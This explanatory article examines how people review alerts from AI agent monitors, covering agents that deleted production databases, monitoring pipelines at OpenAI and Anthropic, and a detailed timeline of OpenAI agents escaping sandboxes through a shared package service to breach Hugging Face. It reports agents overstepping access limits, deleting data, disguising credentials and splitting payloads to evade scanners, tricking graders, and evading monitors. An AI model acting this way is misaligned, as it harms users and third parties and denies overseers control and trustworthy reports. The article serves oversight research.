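# Human review of alerts from AI agent systems, and how trust in agent outputs is exploited

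## What does a person do when an AI agent is flagged?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on someone's behalf through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Automated systems monitor agents and pass some of their actions to human reviewers, who decide whether an action is harmful and whether to stop it. How much protection this gives depends on the reviewer as well as the software. A small case from early 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties.

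On the evening of 26 February, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Fortune (2026) reported the incident, and Grigorev described it himself, as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it has built in a state file. That file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the account as empty, and the agent started to build duplicates of existing systems. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, stopped the agent, asked why there were so many and cancelled the run. Some duplicates had already been created, so he told the agent to find and delete them.

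While it did so, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of his course platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then wrote that it could not finish the deletions the way it had started and would run Terraform's destroy command, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev because Terraform had made the duplicates, so he let the agent run the command. It deleted the live database, with two and a half years of student submissions, along with the network around it and the automated backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the data 24 hours later.

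He does not say how long he had between the agent's message and the command. If it was a minute, he had that long to read the message, find out that the state file had changed, work out that "destroy" now covered the live platform, and press a key. He read the message, but he did not know about the file, so he did not take the other steps.

Some agents do damage before their owners can decide whether to stop them. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that this took nine seconds. The agent used a credential with far wider powers than its purpose required. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the hosting service had no confirmation step for the deletion.

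### Who decides, and when

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own towards a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. The definition excludes AI that only completes lines of code.

A monitor is an automated system, often another AI model, that examines an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, for signs of harm. An alert is the monitor's report, sent to a person or a queue, that something may be wrong. A permission prompt is a request for a person to approve or refuse one agent action before it runs. It can appear without any suspicion of harm. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, a prompt appears before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. The reviewer is whoever judges the alert or prompt.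 When there are many alerts, someone has to triage them, which means sorting them by urgency and deciding who handles each. Some cases also have to be escalated, which means sending them to a person or to someone with more authority.

Reviewers work in three different positions. The most familiar is the user who approves an action before the agent takes it. This user set the task and knows what they meant by it. The action waits for an answer, so the user's absence does no harm, but a user who clicks without reading can let a harmful action through. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

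Grigorev's position was weaker than that, because the agent announced what it would do and went ahead unless he stepped in. Relying on a user to watch a run and interrupt it is demanding, and few users seem to do it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents during a run, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They discussed checking the finished code more than any other form of oversight. The researchers suspect that this was partly because the developers handed over small tasks, which agents finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the interviews are better evidence of what oversight can look like than of how common each habit is. Small tasks also would not explain a lack of monitoring during the runs of several hours that Anthropic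 now promotes.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions have started by default in auto mode, in which a second model acts as an automated reviewer and allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Prompts to the user resume after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user can approve a blocked action so that the agent may retry it. Anthropic lists Terraform's destroy command among the actions blocked by default. Under these settings, Grigorev would have received a notice that the software had blocked an action, which is harder to overlook than a passing remark. He might still have approved the command, because he had read the agent's reason for it and found it sound.

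An analyst who reads an alert after the action has run is left to limit the damage, undo what can be undone and find the cause. The analyst may have fuller logs than the user and more time to read them, but often has to guess what the user wanted. In July 2026, for example, agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, and the company found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible, as Fortune (2026) reported. The alert was valuable for explaining the attack, but it came about a week too late to prevent the worst of it.

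The third position is the on-call responder, who can stop a running system. The responder can still prevent some harm, but the decision has wider effects than a user's, because stopping a system halts everything running on it, including harmless work. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this decision before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation, a test of the agents' abilities, did not need to stop.

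### Catch rate, false alarm rate and precision

A single number cannot describe how well a monitor performs. On a hypothetical day, agents perform 10,020 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 118 of the actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 118 | 9,902 | 10,020 |

The monitor's catch rate is the share of harmful actions that it flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are for harmful actions, here 18 of 118, or about 15%. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and it is easily confused with the monitor's. If a monitor only sends alerts and nobody reads them, it stops no harmful actions, even if it flags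 90% of them.

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is the measure a reviewer experiences directly. Harmless actions so greatly outnumber harmful ones that roughly six alerts in seven on this day are false, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one harmless action in a hundred.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday use, which Anthropic treats as the false alarm rate, and caught 83% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Each of the 52 had either been refused by an employee or come to light later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The share of blocks that are justified also depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, about one block in six would be justified (0.83 correct blocks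 against roughly 4 false alarms per thousand actions). If one in ten thousand were dangerous, about one block in fifty would be justified.

There is also a trade-off between the two rates. Anthropic's system has two stages, a fast filter that errs towards blocking and a slower check of what the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the everyday ones. Adding the slower check removed most of those false alarms but raised the misses to 17%.

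### From an alert to a stopped action

An alert protects nobody by itself. Someone has to see it while there is still something to stop, understand it, and then do something about it. Written as probabilities, with the upright bar read as "given that":

P(harm stopped) = P(flagged) × P(seen in time | flagged) × P(judged correctly | seen) × P(acted on | judged)

A review system can stop only about half of harmful actions even when no single part of it looks bad. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, and a person sees 90% of those alerts in time, judges 70% of the alerts they see correctly, and acts on 90% of those correct judgements. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a study. Of 100 harmful actions, the monitor would flag 90, and the person would see 81 in time, judge about 57 correctly and act on about 51.

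The result can never be higher than the weakest factor, so it matters which factor is improved. Replacing the 0.9 monitor with a perfect one would raise the result from 0.51 to 0.57, while improving the reviewer's judgement from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.66.

Multiplying the four figures assumes that they all describe the same harmful actions. If someone measures a monitor on crude attacks and reviewers on subtle mistakes, the product describes neither. The steps need not be independent, because each figure counts only the cases that survived the previous step. The formula also leaves out anything that prevents harm without review, such as the hidden backup copy at AWS, so Grigorev's case counts as a failure even though he got his data back.

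Where review is most likely to fail depends on the reviewer's role. When a user must approve every command, nearly every harmful command produces a prompt, the action waits until the user has seen it, and refusing takes one key, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the user's judgement. An analyst fails on "in time", because the action is over before the analyst reads the alert. A responder may see the alert early and still fail on the last two factors, by misreading the situation or by lacking the authority or nerve to halt a system that colleagues are using. In June, OpenAI's staff saw the alert, traced its cause, and judged that the evaluation could continue. At PocketOS there was no confirmation step, so the later factors did not apply.

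### Inattention and deception

Inattention is one of two ways a person in any of these positions can let a harmful action through. The person leaves the alert unread, or approves a request without taking in what it would allow. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. It can affect even careful reviewers, because after 50 harmless commands, reading the next one closely feels like wasted effort.

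The other is deception, in the broad sense that an attentive reviewer reads something that gives a false picture, whether or not anyone intended it. Grigorev was attentive enough to catch the first problem that evening, and he read the message that came before the second. The message gave a sensible reason for deleting the duplicates but left out the one fact that mattered, what the state file now contained. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, makes such an account easier to accept. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged finished work partly by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One of them said that agents were wrong about their own reasons perhaps a tenth of the time, and sounded just as confident when they were.

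Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and they mislead a reviewer to different degrees. An overeager agent goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find, and the step looks like ordinary problem-solving. An agent may also misjudge what a command will affect, as Grigorev's did, and then its explanation contains the same mistake. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction, which can turn the agent's messages into an attack on the reviewer as well. Finally, a model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said when it published the list that it did not see this in practice.

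The two failures need different remedies. Sending fewer prompts may help a tired reviewer, but it does little for one who reads carefully and believes a false account. To prevent the second failure, Anthropic removed the agent's own messages from what its automated reviewer sees, so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision. Human reviewers usually see the agent's explanation along with the command, and it is often the only part in plain language. An attacker can also choose the action and the story that a reviewer is most likely to misjudge. If someone had measured a figure like the 0.7 above on honest mistakes, it could be far too high for a planned attack.

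## How does an alert get from an automated monitor to a person?

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) recounts one case OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. The agent disguised suspicious content and built a payload in steps so small that none of them looked wrong, then gave up and finished the job within the rules. An employee who checked only the finished work would probably have noticed nothing. For a person to learn of such a case, software has to record the session, a monitor has to examine the record, and an alert has to reach someone whose job is to review it.

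### The record

A monitor can examine only what someone has logged. In OpenAI's standard internal setup, the log of an agent's session, which developers call a trajectory, includes the messages from the user, the developer and the agent, the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), and every tool call and its result. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the remainder comes mostly from custom or local setups. The figure applies only to that traffic. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training and inference run in which a model used tools.

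From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who converse with Anthropic's models and rate the answers produced some 133 million exchanges without the filters meant to catch help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. As a result, no flag from this traffic reached a reviewer, and anything the filters would have flagged could be found later only by going back to the raw transcripts. These filters look for misuse by people rather than misconduct by agents, but an agent monitor with its logging switched off would fail in the same way.

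A developer can search transcripts long afterwards if they have been kept. Anthropic ran a two-stage sweep of 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That was too many for any team of people to read, so Anthropic used its own models, along with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, to work out what had happened. Even so, it did not find a January incident until August.

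### What the monitor examines

OpenAI's March monitor, built on its model GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the whole session after it ended. This suits cases like the "Access is denied" one, where the evidence lies in the sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar episode with a model made for very long tasks. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the agent, which then disguised the credential so the scanner would miss it. OpenAI had been checking whether each action was allowed. It replaced that check with a monitor that follows the session as it develops and assesses what the actions are leading to.

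Reading an agent's reasoning helps more in detecting some kinds of harm than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough on their own. Without the reasoning, though, deliberate underperformance looks like an honest failure. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating material than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and when testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A reviewer of such a model may therefore get fewer alerts about subtle misconduct, and less evidence with each one.

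Having a large model examine everything takes a lot of computing power. Since August, OpenAI's internal monitoring has worked in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the short unit of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence. A person sees only what still looks suspicious after these stages. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

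When alerts pass through more than one filter, the first filter's catch rate overstates the share of harmful sessions that reach a reviewer. For example, if the first filter flags 90% of harmful sessions and a second keeps 80% of those, only 72% reach a reviewer. A developer who tests its monitor with planted attacks should therefore count how many reach a person, rather than how many set off the first filter.

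### Category and severity

The March monitor gave each suspicious session a category and a severity level. The Astra system card defines a severity scale from 0 to 4. Low-severity cases include an agent that overstates its success. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says this level has come up only in false alarms and artificial tests of the monitor. The card gives no number for what OpenAI called "moderate" in March.

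The severity level at which human review starts determines how many cases people have to review. To compare Astra with Sol, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions, with simulated tools, and had its monitor grade the results. The monitor flagged Astra at severity 1 or 2 on about 7,400 tasks (13.62%) and at severity 3 or higher on 34 tasks. A team that reviewed everything from severity 1 upwards would have had more than 200 times as many cases as one that started at severity 3.

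An action can get a low severity grade even if it could have caused harm. When OpenAI replayed past incidents with the long-task model under its new safeguards, it judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. In one of those misses, the agent responded to stuck processes with a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. A reviewer who graded the attempt instead of the outcome might well have rated it more severe.

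### The alert and the verdict

In the March system, the monitor finished its review and alerted the teams responsible within 30 minutes of the end of a session. If an agent deleted a database ten minutes into a three-hour session, the alert could therefore come three hours and twenty minutes later. Any wait for a person to respond was additional. Since August, OpenAI has aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity.

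Over about five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day and fewer than one for every 10,000 trajectories. Many came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the safeguards. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The moderate alerts went to members of two groups, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation.

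These reviewers saw only the sessions that looked problematic, which OpenAI presents as a way to limit how much of its employees' work other people read. The sessions had already ended, but the reviewers could still change the conditions that had led to the behaviour. In the "Access is denied" case, OpenAI concluded that its developer prompt (the standing instructions the agent receives with every task) had encouraged the behaviour, and rewrote the prompt. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

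Verdicts can also change the monitor itself. The first version of the monitor for long tasks was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI says it has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often without weakening the protection. Learning from verdicts alone is risky because they exist only for sessions that the monitor flagged. They include false alarms, which are a reason to relax the threshold, but none of the missed cases that would be a reason to tighten it.

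OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know how many cases its March monitor misses in everyday traffic, and that measuring this would take more targeted tests. It reports that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, as well as others, but the problems employees notice are likely to be easy to spot. The monitor also performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI says the test was in several respects easier for the monitor than real use. Neither result gives a catch rate for the sessions that matter most, in which an agent does something harmful and nobody suspects it.

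### Alerts to outside customers

When OpenAI released Astra, it extended this kind of monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The person who judges the alert is now usually the user, or someone at the company whose software runs the agent. That company connects to Astra through OpenAI's API, an interface for other programs, and its own software often carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

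According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor raises an alert when an agent's reasoning and actions show signs that it has misread its instructions and the consequences could be serious. Each alert has one of four categories, listed in OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*: possibly unintended transfer of data, access to data, destructive activity, or "other". An alert does not establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule.

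OpenAI sends the alert by webhook, an automatic message from its servers to a server that the customer runs. The customer has to set up the webhook for each project. When the message arrives, the customer's server checks the signature that proves where it came from and confirms receipt. The message contains only an identification number, which the server then uses to fetch the alert. If the server does not confirm receipt within a few seconds, OpenAI tries again at growing intervals for up to 72 hours, according to OpenAI's *Webhooks*. The server confirms receipt automatically, so a successful delivery does not show that anyone has read the alert.

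Sometimes the same message arrives twice, and the customer can use its identifier to discard the copy. It is harder to tell when two separate alerts concern the same piece of work. An alert has nine fields, including the category, the time, the model and the identifiers of the request and the response, but it has no field for the conversation or for severity. To merge related alerts or put the worst ones first, a customer has to match them against its own records.

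Those records also matter for judging the alert. The reason given in an alert is a standard description of its category, and this field is empty for customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep their content. OpenAI's own reviewers start with a flagged session and its full history, while a customer starts with a category and two identifiers and has to find the rest. A customer that keeps few logs may be unable to tell whether the alert was right.

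### Why an alert does not stop the agent

Sending an alert and stopping an agent are separate functions in OpenAI's API, and setting up a webhook does not turn on automatic stopping. Whether the system can stop a conversation depends on how the customer's software makes its requests. If a request carries information linking it to an earlier conversation, the monitor can block whatever comes next. OpenAI also monitors requests without this information, according to its developer guide and the system card, but it cannot connect them into one trajectory or halt the agent automatically. However, OpenAI's help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists only linked requests as monitored. This monitoring does not cover requests made through Chat Completions, an older interface.

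Even a successful stop can come too late, because the monitor does not hold up the agent's actions. The agent may finish deleting data before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation does not restore the data. According to OpenAI's documentation, the "request_paused" field in an alert means only that the system registered a block. It does not confirm that the agent stopped.

When the system blocks a conversation, the customer's software receives an error. Under the developer guide, the software should then send no further actions for that conversation and should not retry the task automatically. The customer should keep the relevant records and show the available information to the responsible user or operator, who compares what the agent did with what they wanted. A blocked conversation generally cannot be resumed. A program that retries after any error would violate this procedure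 because it would not distinguish a safety block from a connection failure.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), users of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex may be asked to review work the monitor has paused before the task continues. The user opens the findings, compares them with the instructions and the agent's recent actions, and can let the agent continue if the work was safe. The monitor stays active afterwards and can pause the task again. On a phone, or under zero data retention, the system may end the conversation without a detailed explanation, and then the user can only check the work already done.

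Organisations can collect these events in one place. OpenAI offers webhooks so that a customer's security team can track and investigate possible misconduct across products. A company with a security operations centre (the team that watches its systems for attacks) could send agent alerts there, alongside its other alerts. Alerts from Codex follow one route when an employee signs in through ChatGPT and another when the employee uses an API key. The company has to configure each route separately, and only an owner of the ChatGPT workspace can configure the first. A company that sets up only one will miss alerts from work done through the other.

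### Choosing a route

Anthropic sends its internal cases to researchers. According to a reading of its August 2026 risk report by ai.rud.is (2026), a second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to specialists in AI control, the study of how to limit harm from models that may not be trustworthy. That is also about seven a day, but the two companies' agents can't be compared well on these counts, because Anthropic's is taken after filtering and OpenAI's includes deliberate tests. Anthropic's monitoring does not cover all of its agent use, and there are simple ways to disable it, which the company describes only in an unredacted version of the report. Cases can also start outside the monitoring of agent sessions, and an earlier Anthropic risk report lists employees noticing things in ordinary use, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports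 from outside users.

These systems, together with the permission prompts of Claude Code, handle silence in quite different ways.

| Route | Who judges | When | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code permission prompt | The user | Before the action | The action waits |
| ChatGPT or Codex pause | The user | During the task, perhaps after the action | The task stays paused |
| OpenAI API, linked requests | The customer's user or staff | During the task, perhaps after the action | The blocked conversation stays stopped |
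| OpenAI API, unlinked requests | The customer's staff, if they set up a webhook | During the task or later | The agent can continue |
| OpenAI internal monitor, March 2026 | Two central teams | After the session | Any harm remains |
| Anthropic internal monitoring | AI control researchers | After filtering, about 50 cases a week | Any harm remains |

Of the arrangements described here, only reviewing an action before it happens can prevent the first harmful step. If that step is irreversible, such as deleting backups, it may be the only one that matters. But a reviewer has less information at that point. The agent that met the "Access is denied" error split its work into harmless-looking pieces, and a reviewer shown one piece at a time might have approved them all. OpenAI says that faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an action takes place. Until then, it makes sense to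 require advance approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, and to review whole sessions for patterns. OpenAI's developer guide similarly advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions even when the monitor is running.

The user knows better than a central team what the task was meant to do, but the harm may fall on someone else. In one simulated severity 3 case from the Astra system card, a user asked the agent to find out why notifications were arriving twice. The agent took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user might be happy with this, since it could help solve the problem, but the person responsible for the credential and the people who wrote the messages might not be. Users also want their tasks finished, which gives them a reason to press "continue". For actions that involve other people's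 data or shared systems, the alert should go to both the user and someone without a stake in the task.

Central review conflicts with privacy because the reviewer needs to see the conversation to judge it. Showing people only flagged sessions, as OpenAI does internally, keeps most conversations private, but nobody reads the ones the monitor misses. Zero data retention protects privacy further and can leave even the user without an explanation. A customer that chooses it for good reasons, such as handling medical records, must do more of the investigation itself and needs better logs of its own.

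The last column of the table is the one to settle first, because alerts do go unanswered when people are asleep, have changed jobs, or have left webhooks pointing at servers that no longer exist. Stopping the agent by default leaves work unfinished if the alert was false, while letting it continue allows whatever it does next if the alert was true. OpenAI now leans towards stopping for the most serious internal alerts. It expects the teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, though this still relies on people to make the pause. No such rule covers an unlinked API request, and if the customer has not built a way to halt the agent, the agent can keep working while the alert is unread.

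## What went wrong when alerts were raised before the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the agents kept running or resumed within days. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives enough dates and times to trace what staff saw and decided.

Some of the agents were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most were supposed to work alone, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and many were meant to have no internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, which supplied software packages and could reach the internet. The agents used it to leave messages for one another and, later, to get out.

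### Two early warnings

Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. Around that time, without an automated alert, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told. Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not know the board existed. Either the team's observation never reached them, or it reached them without its importance being made clear.

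On 27 June, a security tool raised the first automated alert after detecting a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the previous evening. The responders linked the sweep to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but the on-call staff let the run continue. Over the following week, the agents ran commands on Artifactory and shared credentials through the board.

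This was a failure of interpretation. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision, but it may have been that ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. The target should have worried the staff, because the agents had been told to attack the software in their task but were attacking the service that helped to contain them.

Unclear authority may also have contributed. According to OpenAI's report, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which leaves it unclear who had the final say. OpenAI has since promised to define who can stop a run. This suggests that this authority was not clearly assigned in June, though it does not show that anyone wanted to stop the run and lacked the authority to do so.

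The responders worked out what the agents were doing but underestimated how much it mattered. The agents do not seem to have misled them. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, although they did try to trick the automated graders. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, similarly found that the agents put less effort into avoiding humans than into evading automated security checks.

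Stopping that one run might not have prevented the breach, because agents had already created administrator accounts and the later attack used a different weakness in Artifactory. To change the outcome, OpenAI would also have had to keep the evaluation off until it knew why agents in separate sandboxes were communicating.

### The outage of 4 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made the service unavailable. According to the main text of OpenAI's report, a monitoring system raised an alert on 5 July, but according to the timeline at the end, responders noticed the unusual activity while restoring the service. If the timeline is right, responders discovered the agents' administrator access only because of the outage, nine days after the agents had gained it.

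The responders opened a security incident and found an unauthorised user account, scripts that could run commands, and altered settings. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the service's developer. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

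The responders quickly found the security hole and closed it, which would have been a competent response to an ordinary intrusion. But the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company then gave agents of the same kind another chance to look for holes. Some of these agents came from a model whose training had overlapped with the first message board.

The leaders of the response still did not know about the board, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the board, removing the most visible sign that agents were cooperating. The main failure here was poor communication between teams. A stray message, a port sweep or a crashed server is fairly easy to explain away on its own, but someone who knew about all three would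 have had much better reason to keep the evaluations off.

The way OpenAI classified the incident probably made this harder. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a traditional security incident and disclosed it the day after it started investigating, but treated the wiki case as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. A security team asks how an intruder got in, but someone studying misalignment would also ask why the agents kept trying, which was the more useful question on 5 July. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit either category.

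### A breach without an alert

OpenAI's report records no alert between 8 and 13 July, when agents returned to the internet, collected Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them or any other suitable monitoring on these evaluations, so detection failed.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

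The alert that finally led to containment was for unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory, and it came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. This activity was part of an intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, separate from the actions that had led to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had not also intruded into OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to find out about the breach.

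By 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the machines Artifactory ran on. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert and three minutes after an agent solved its assigned task. OpenAI does not say when a person first read the alert, so it is unclear how much of the delay was spent waiting for someone to read it and how much was spent investigating.

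Containment continued into 20 July. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Each company held only part of the evidence until the responders contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

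The response was faster in at least one similar case. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an OpenAI model on 28 July when its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and within roughly an hour it had stopped the related evaluations and contained the problem. That case was much smaller, so the comparison is rough.

| Date | Signal | Response | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
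| Late May | A team sees the message board and disallowed internet access | None described | Passing on information |
| 27 June | Security tool detects a port sweep | Staff find the cause and let the run continue | Interpretation, possibly authority |
| 5 July | Unusual activity in Artifactory around the outage | Service rebuilt, evaluations resumed on 7 July | Passing on information |
| 8–13 July | No alert recorded | None | Detection |
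| 19 July | Security tool detects unusual account activity | Staff begin stopping runs after 5 hours 34 minutes | Speed |

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it wrote "should have". "Should have" seems right at least for 5 July, because people inside the company already had the missing information.

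Nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable account of these decisions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, but that work examined the agents rather than the staff. Greenblatt notes in a summary for Redwood that OpenAI set the period in scope as 7 to 13 July, so the investigation centred on the days after the three early warnings.

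### The new rules

OpenAI now addresses the gap in detection by requiring monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and now pages responders at any hour about the most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary. Responders can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to at least pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

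In June the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new pause rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless staff can show that nothing is wrong, and "real but acceptable" is no longer a sufficient answer. The rule would have covered the June alert only if someone had graded a port sweep as severe. A responder could also still call an alert about hacking a false positive when the test is about hacking.

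CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes unresolved problems as pausing the work automatically, but people still have to pause it. When OpenAI published the rules in August, it was still building a way to terminate an evaluation if nobody answers a page within a short time. It was also developing a tool to halt all runs of a certain kind, such as every run of one evaluation. That tool would have helped on 19 July, when responders needed to know which runs to stop and only later connected the alert to ExploitGym.

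OpenAI is also writing a protocol that sets out which behaviour must be escalated, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must take part in the response. It covers problems that employees notice as well as automated alerts, so there should now be a way to escalate an observation like the one in May. It will also specify who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the evaluations resumed on 7 July before anyone had understood the agents' behaviour.

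If responders had followed the 30-minute rule on 19 July after a page at 12:03, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before agents were reading the secrets. They would still have had to remove the accounts and credentials that agents had left behind.

### Would the current monitor have caught the agents?

OpenAI says that if its current monitor had been running, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Some evidence supports this. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the graders, and although OpenAI saw them try to manipulate the record of their actions, none of those attempts changed the logs its monitors see.

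But OpenAI ran this test after it knew what had happened. While investigating, it used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's ability to find the types of behaviour involved. Success on the same events is therefore only weak evidence that the monitor would catch future ones. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in improving the monitor. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for this test, so it is unclear how many harmless hacking runs would have set off the same page.

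OpenAI also does not say which event would have triggered the page. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. A page more than a day earlier would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the message board. That would have left enough time to prevent the breach by stopping the runs. But OpenAI did not use the two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the breach, so an extra day of warning would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently from the staff in June.

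### 20 September

The new rules soon applied to a real case. An agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post and was not supposed to have access to the live internet. It found a gap in the network filtering and used it to question an outside chatbot.

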